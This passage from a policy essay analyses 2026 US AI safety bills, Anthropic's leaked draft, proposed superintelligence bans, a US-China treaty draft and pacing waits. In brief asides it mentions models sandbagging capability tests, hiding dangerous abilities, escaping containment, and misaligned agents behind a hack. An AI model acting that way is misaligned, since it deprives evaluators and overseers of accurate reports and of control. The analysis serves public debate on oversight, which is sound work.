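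Government evaluators have no client to please, but an agency has to recruit and pay them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal that would require CAISI to test every advanced model before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. How well such a requirement works depends on whether the agency has enough staff to finish the tests on time. The SAFE AI Act would need even more evaluators, because they would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. But it would settle in law whether rules apply to a model that a company never sells, which Europeans are still debating.

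The July FRONTIER Act exempted assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would see little of the results. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. If a company misled its evaluators, its staff might be the only people who knew.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in making developers pay for harm. It would make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and it would impose civil penalties for violations. Under the liability rule, Hugging Face could probably have recovered the cost of the hack from OpenAI without showing which precaution OpenAI's engineers had neglected. But neither liability nor penalties can make a company pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the power to block models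 matters more for the largest risks.

### Limits on how fast AI may improve

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would allow CAISI to require a developer to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on what goes into developing its models.

Suppose a company's best model can finish software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and that the length of task it can finish doubles every four months. After a year, it would be 64 hours. If the company were limited to one doubling a year, it could only reach 16 hours, and would have to weaken any stronger model or leave it unused.

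A limit on a model's capabilities is hard to enforce because a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it, and the model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose. Inspectors could more easily check a limit on inputs, such as the number of chips a company uses for training. But better algorithms let companies train more capable models with the same chips, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

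It could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and therefore the extreme form of recursive self-improvement. Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". A company could have an engineer approve every experiment its AI systems propose, but if they propose a thousand a day, the engineer will be approving work nobody has understood. It also matters who specifies the levels. If companies propose their own and CAISI can't reject lax ones, the provision will share SB 53's weakness of letting developers write the commitments they have to keep.

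The act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, in which case the act's limits on it would start only after it had happened.

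An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials had still not settled which incidents counted. That suggests Congress should put the important definitions in the act itself and start the simpler duties early. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, gave officials 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents.

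### What happens to a model with a 5% risk

Suppose testers estimate a 5% chance that a new model, once released, will enable someone to make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion. Suppose also that keeping a harmless model off the market for a year costs its developer and users $2 billion.

If the testers are right, about five out of every 100 such models would lead to the disaster and 95 would not. Blocking all of them would cost 95 × $2 billion = $190 billion, while releasing all of them would cost 5 × $100 billion = $500 billion. Blocking is the better policy, even though it would be a mistake for 95 of the 100.

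More generally, if *B* is the cost of blocking a harmless model and *L* is the cost of releasing a dangerous one, the government should block a model when the probability of disaster is above

*B* / (*B* + *L*).

Here that is 2/102, or about 2%. A rule that required the disaster to be more likely than not would make sense only if blocking a harmless model were as bad as the disaster.

Under the MONITOR Act, this model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. The developer would have to persuade officials that the remaining risk was acceptable, and officials who were unsure could wait. They would be blamed for a disaster they had allowed, but hardly anyone would blame them for a medicine that arrived a year late. Under licensing, officials are therefore most likely to err by holding back harmless models.

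Under the SAFE AI Act, the same model could be lawful for the first 18 months and unlawful afterwards, once the government had standards. Officials would then compare the 5% risk with the limit in the standards, and the model would fail if the limit was 1%. Before then, they would have only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Ten thousand deaths would be serious, but the company's lawyers could argue that the danger was not immediate because an attacker would need months to make the pathogen.

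The revised FRONTIER Act sets no federal safety standard that the model would have to meet. An independent evaluator could report the 5%, but the company could still release the model unless the government ordered it to stop. Officials who disliked regulation, or who feared that China would catch up, might never give the order. So the likely error is that a dangerous model is released because officials fail to act.

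Anthropic's draft would make it even harder to block a model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could act against a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The pathogen is far above that threshold, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

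American civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so much depends on what the government must prove. A 5% chance of the deaths would be too low if it must prove that they will probably happen, but might be enough if it must prove only that a real risk of them exists, though the company would again dispute that the risk was imminent. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, since the government must prove it to get an order at all, but listing only the harms of blocking does tilt the decision against an order.

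Under American law, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the government must show that a dietary supplement is unsafe to ban it. The Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in slimming pills, in 1997 but did not ban supplements containing it until 2004, by which time it had reports of more than 100 deaths.

Still, Anthropic had a reason to fear the opposite error when it wrote its draft. In June the administration put export controls on the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had effectively shut the models down without any public explanation. Outsiders could not judge whether officials had good grounds. Weighing costs can also be sensible. If the 5% risk were of a $1 billion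 accident instead of a pandemic, releasing 100 such models would cost about $5 billion in accidents, while blocking them would cost $190 billion.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared the proposed court procedure to the rules for urgent workplace dangers, and said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. The government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with a quick route to court for the company. This is the better arrangement for a model like the one in the example. The order could lapse after, say, two weeks unless a judge extended it, which would do little harm if the model were safe and would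 still give officials time to act if it were dangerous. The arrangement would work less well if the judge required proof that the disaster was probable before extending the order.

The effect of the burden of proof also depends on the choice of tester, because the 5% estimate is a judgement that another evaluator might not share. Suppose three evaluators would put the risk at 1%, 5% and 12%. A developer free to choose would hire the first, whose estimate is below the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile, and a regulator who relied on that report would let the model through.

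### Is Anthropic capturing its regulators?

In October 2025, after Clark published an essay saying he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory is that a company frightens the public so that legislators pass rules too expensive for its smaller rivals to follow. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, reports that Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

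The leaked draft can be used to test the theory, since it records what Anthropic asked for when it didn't expect the public to be watching, and it doesn't fit the theory well. Evaluators who certify themselves would be cheap, and officials could hardly ever use the power to block models, so it would not keep a start-up out of the market. The company's support for SB 53 doesn't fit either, because that law puts its heavier duties on companies with large revenues, and Anthropic praised it for sparing start-ups.

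Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic used its reputation for caution to promote rules too weak to restrain it. The draft supports this accusation better. It would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe enough, and it would have stopped the states from doing so instead. Anthropic had also pointed out that SB 53 would formalise practices the company already followed. It is odd for Anthropic to want a law that can't be updated when it believes its technology may kill people on a huge scale and its founder expects AI to be improving itself within a year or so.

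Cimino replied that Anthropic had been advocating the ideas in the draft for months, and that members of Congress wanted to know what those ideas would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what the company would eventually like, including its ideas on pacing, which were too new to put into legal language, and that the threshold for catastrophic harm came from California law. He conceded that the passage on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He also agreed that the standard for blocking a model can't be so high that the government never uses the power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported the promised revision four days after the leak.

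The point about negotiation has some merit. People who want a bill passed often ask for what they think they can get, and some members of Congress won't vote for AI rules unless the bill also restrains regulation in some other way. But it is strange to make concessions in an opening offer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was still circulating the draft in September, when the incidents and Coxon's resignation had already made stronger rules possible. Hashim finds parts of the draft better than the July FRONTIER Act, especially on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, so it was not simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

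Mowshowitz offers another explanation, that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The export controls and the company's quarrel with the Defense Department make this easy to believe. If the company got its way, the result would still be regulatory capture, because the rules would serve its interests at the public's expense, but that would not show that its warnings are insincere. If Anthropic raised the alarm to get a convenient law, the plan has gone badly, since the alarm has helped produce three proposals that are all less convenient for the company than its own.

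### The quarrel over state laws

Pre-emption has divided supporters of regulation more than any other question. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. LawAI says the plan would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Amodei called it too blunt, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't override state law by decree, so the order also asked his advisers to draft a federal law to do it. The order proposed exempting only a few kinds of state law, including child safety laws.

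Trahan and Obernolte's June draft was a compromise. Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year plan, accepted real federal duties for AI developers, and Trahan accepted three years of pre-emption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the draft turned a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. LawAI also opposed the draft, but thought a similar one with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

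The July bill partly did that by limiting its pre-emption to new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, rather than covering everything about the development of AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI, welcomed the change in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, but ARI still objected. By December the revised FRONTIER Act had dropped pre-emption of stronger state laws, and neither of the other two bills included it.

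Supporters of pre-emption say that a company shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. So far the burden is small, because California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically and a company can use much the same reporting procedure in all three. The burden would grow if states began to license models. A developer that wanted to release a model nationally would have to wait for the slowest state, and that state's officials would be deciding for people who never elected them. Cimino's best precedents are federal control of nuclear safety and of high-risk medical devices, where requiring approval from every state would be very hard to manage.

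But in those cases the federal government took on the job of judging safety. Anthropic's draft would have removed state powers without giving a federal agency equivalent ones. It would have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Under the draft, California could not have adopted the emergency shutdown power that Newsom's administration recommended a month later. Purser argues that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least set up a federal system that can change with the technology.

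Not all Republicans want federal law to pre-empt state AI laws. Maloy says the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards, and Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Conservatives who usually distrust federal power have a reason to favor keeping state laws. So do people who worry about who will run the Commerce Department, because state laws would still apply if a future secretary refused to enforce the federal one.

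### After the November elections

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The original FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Beyer's office released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

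Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed lapses when it ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. They lose little by this, since they published the new texts too late for Congress to do serious work on them this year. Beyer says he and his co-sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for suggestions.

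A Democratic majority won't be enough to pass these bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and Trump, who has said that AI companies should police themselves, can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The sponsors therefore need more Republicans than Maloy. Her support suggests that some will accept strict federal rules if their states can keep their own, but others have wanted pre-emption since 2025 and may demand it in exchange for their votes. Congress would then return to the bargain that Trahan and Obernolte tried to make in June, though Democrats now have three stronger texts to start from.

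## Proposals to slow or prohibit the development of superintelligence

The three bills in Congress would let officials stop a particular model. Some people who fear extinction want governments to forbid superintelligence altogether, and others, including the head of Anthropic, want companies to approach it more slowly.

### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence that would last until scientists reach a broad consensus that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in" (FLI, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, as well as religious leaders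 and political figures from the left and the right.

The 2023 pause letter asked for a six-month pause, whereas the prohibition in the new statement would last until its two conditions are met. FLI did not say who would decide when that had happened.

Scientific consensus is the harder condition to meet. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about whether there is a danger, so they are unlikely to agree soon that it has been removed. Researchers would also have to judge a system that nobody has built, using evidence from weaker ones that might behave differently. The ban could last for many decades if consensus means that nearly all experts agree, but if a bare majority is enough, governments could lift it while 40% of experts still expected a disaster.

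Public buy-in is easier to measure, at least for one country. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that FLI's own poll found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. This is good evidence that Americans have not consented to superintelligence, but it doesn't establish what would count as consent. A later poll showing 55% in favour could result from a differently worded question or a good month for the industry. A vote by an elected legislature to lift the ban would be more convincing if it came after scientists had reported and after polls had shown steady support for a year or more, including among people who had heard the case against.

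Even that would cover only one country, and a superintelligence built in California would also endanger people in Nigeria. Requiring support in every country would give each government a veto, while requiring it only in the developers' countries would leave out most of the people at risk. The argument from consent favours some kind of international vote, but no existing body could hold one that both the US and Chinese governments would obey.

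### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The ban would be permanent, which makes it stricter than the FLI statement. A separate, temporary pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency.

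The bill's pause would give companies a reason to want the new agency running quickly, because they could not resume advanced development until it was ready. Companies usually gain when a new agency is slow to hire staff and write rules, because they can carry on as before. But the pause would also give them a reason to want weak rules, and opponents of AI could prolong it by blocking the agency's budget.

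The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

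FLI defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms every human at nearly everything. The bill's first test sets a lower bar, requiring only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's best models solve famous mathematical problems and do software jobs that take skilled people a day, so a court could conclude that they already qualify. The ban would then cover products that millions of people use. The second test addresses the danger more directly, but nobody can safely check whether a system could overthrow a government, and one that could might hide the ability.

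American law can't stop companies in other countries from building superintelligence, so Sanders and Casar's legislation would direct the government to seek agreements against building it anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Campaigners had already drafted such agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and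 China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing applications that are safe.

The draft would prohibit training with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Developers could train with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declared the training and let inspectors monitor it. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory, and anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

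The chip limit and the training limit fit together. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, the rate in the earlier European example, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would perform

16 × (4 × 10^14) = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

A small cluster would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. To get there sooner, a cheat would have to hide a much larger cluster, which would need a lot of electricity and cooling. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips those companies produce. For the largest training runs, these chips come fairly close to an equivalent of enriched uranium, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI has no true equivalent.

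Counting chips is easier than finding out what they compute. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks much like answering customers' questions. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need access to the software, which might expose trade secrets or military work. The companies and armed forces of both countries would resist giving that access.

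Algorithmic progress is a bigger threat to the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take 10^24 in less than seven years. If the requirement fell to a quarter every year, the same drop would take just over three years. Kaplan's account of how much Anthropic owes to better algorithms suggests that the faster case is plausible. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would make cheating harder to detect, such as work on better ways to train one model across many small, scattered clusters.

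The prohibition on research is the most intrusive part of the draft. An idea for a better algorithm can fit on one page, so a government looking for one would have to watch what researchers write and whom they work for. AI systems now do some of this research too, so inspectors would have to check what companies were using models for as well as which models they were training. But without the prohibition, the limit on training would delay superintelligence by only a few years.

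Each government would enforce the rules at home, and a joint technical body would verify that it did. If a country broke the rules, or stayed outside the agreement and pursued superintelligence, members would first apply pressure through measures such as trade restrictions. As a last resort, they could attack its AI hardware through sabotage or military force. Such threats might deter a small state, but they are of little use between the United States and China, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The agreement would last only while both governments preferred mutual restraint to a race, as in the trust dilemma.

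Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

### What China has said

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger more openly than Americans who cite a race with China tend to assume. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that included the possibility that AI would seek power and try to take control from humans. That November President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI at Davos that nobody can confidently step on the accelerator without working brakes.

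At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, joined Hinton and Bengio in proposing "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which comes close to a ban on full recursive self-improvement.

But officials can acknowledge a risk without agreeing to inspections. China also wants to lead the world in AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese officials may see an American call for restraint as an attempt to preserve America's lead if it comes with tighter chip controls. The closest thing so far to a joint safety measure is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White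 House and China agreed on in September 2026. Amodei (2026) mentions the agreement approvingly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### From stopping to pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, before Coxon's resignation, employees of several AI companies published the open letter Pacing the Frontier. SmarterX lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories.

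The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The modest wording helps to explain why people at rival companies could all sign. The request is also sensible, because governments can't invent ways to monitor chips in the middle of an emergency.

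Some critics saw no emergency coming. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought that AI writing more of Anthropic's code showed only that the AI was helpful. That was a reasonable interpretation in June, because a company can produce more code without making discoveries faster. By November, however, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

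In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for companies to slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about later, dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He thought the models had since become an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face hack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

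On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for a federal law. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
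5. The government could block the training or use of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The outline is much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability. This makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to sustain, unless a later bill drops these parts.

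### A 90-day wait for a developer with a four-month cycle

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 120 days and uses each new model from its first day to help build the next. A 90-day wait would lengthen a generation to 210 days if all research stopped during the wait, but researchers can continue with the previous model, which has already completed its own wait.

Say that research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the previous one. In 90 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 60 days with the new one. They have another 60 days of work left, so the generation takes 150 days, and the wait has cost 30 days instead of 90. In general, a wait of *w* days delays each generation by

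*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days,

where *r* is how many times as fast research goes with the new model. The table shows how long a generation would take.

| Wait | Research 1.1 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 121 days | 125 days | 129 days |
| 60 days | 125 days | 140 days | 160 days |
| 90 days | 128 days | 150 days | 180 days |

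The rule slows a developer only a little while each model is a slightly better researcher than the last, and most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is what Amodei fears. He compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If generations started to take less than 90 days, the previous model might still be in its waiting period too, and researchers would have to use an even older one.

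A more detailed model also produces modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both papers use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their estimates aren't independent.

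These delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. The forecasts behind them are also sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. That one change moved the predicted automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is far longer than the delay the wait adds in any of these estimates, so nobody can say with confidence how much time a given rule would add.

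Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He supposes that dangerous AI is six model generations away, in which case waiting 14 days for each would delay it by at most 84 days, and by less if research continued with older models.

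Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's sales, but Lifland calculates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, which may matter more than the delay.

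### Which model has to wait?

The wait Amodei proposes would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If the law compared each version only with its predecessor, a company could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps. For example, if a company improved its model by 5% every two weeks, no version would be significantly better than the one before, but after ten steps the model would be 63% better than at the start.

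annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would close this gap by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait. The clock would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so the company couldn't register one version and use another.

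This precision could discourage repairs. If testers found a flaw on day 80 and engineers fixed it, the repaired model would have a new fingerprint and a new 90-day wait, so a company in a hurry might prefer to leave the flaw alone. Exempting small repairs would remove that incentive, but someone would have to decide what counts as small. annawang includes an emergency exception, but only for responding to a specific incident.

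Outsiders also can't see how a company uses a model internally. An engineer could use the waiting model to help with an experiment or to write training data for its successor. Embedded evaluators could look for this in the company's records, so the fourth part of Amodei's outline depends on the third.

Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than let the government block models case by case. This cap is a limit on inputs, like one that the SAFE AI Act would allow, and better algorithms would weaken both.

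### Rivals abroad and lost benefits

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to use its lead to slow down a little, while keeping that lead through chip controls and seeking coordination with China. Any delay would then have to be shorter than the lead. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, a delay of 126 days might use up most of it.

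Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, more than any American lead could allow, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

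Which side is right depends largely on how long safety research needs, and neither side can show how long that is. It also depends on whether China's leaders would pause if they trusted others to do the same (a trust dilemma) or would keep racing regardless (a prisoner's dilemma). A short pause with a fixed end would limit what the pausing countries lose if China kept racing, and would give some evidence of how China responds, though a few months may be too little time for Beijing to change course.

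Restraint also delays any benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a delay of 126 days would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points to make up for the deaths AI would have prevented in that time. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would probably accept that delay if the time were used for safety work. A permanent ban is much harder to justify in this way, because the number of deaths AI could have prevented keeps growing.

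wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that even a temporary pause could become permanent. AI progress depends on enormous investment, investors are easily frightened, and money that leaves might not come back. This is a serious objection to a pause of unknown length like the one Sanders and Casar want. But investment in AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it returned both times, if slowly. The objection has little force against a 90-day wait, during which a company could still sell the new model.

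If sales were allowed during the delay, a foreign developer could pay for access to a model and use it in its own research before the company that built it could do the same. Legislators could prevent some of this by requiring companies to check who their customers are, or by delaying sales too, but delaying sales would also make the public wait.

### The antitrust lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and cite the July letter as evidence that coordination began earlier,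 according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026).

The plaintiffs object to agreements among rival companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

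None of the companies had commented by the time Huamani wrote. Amodei had raised the legal difficulty in the essay, saying it would help if the government mediated talks between companies or at least enabled them. He also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day may just share an opinion. The case would be stronger if the companies had exchanged private promises about when to train their next models. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't help the plaintiffs much, because the company adopted it without requiring anything from its rivals.

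If an agreement between AI companies were proved, safety might be a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said a profession can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is unsafe, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies can often agree on technical safety standards, such as how to seal a test environment, but an agreement to release better models less often looks more like the engineers' rule.

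The law therefore makes it risky for companies to give each other the assurances they would need to slow down together. A statute that imposed the same wait on every developer would remove most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the government instead of a deal with its rivals. An exemption for private agreements would be quicker, but companies could use safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers.
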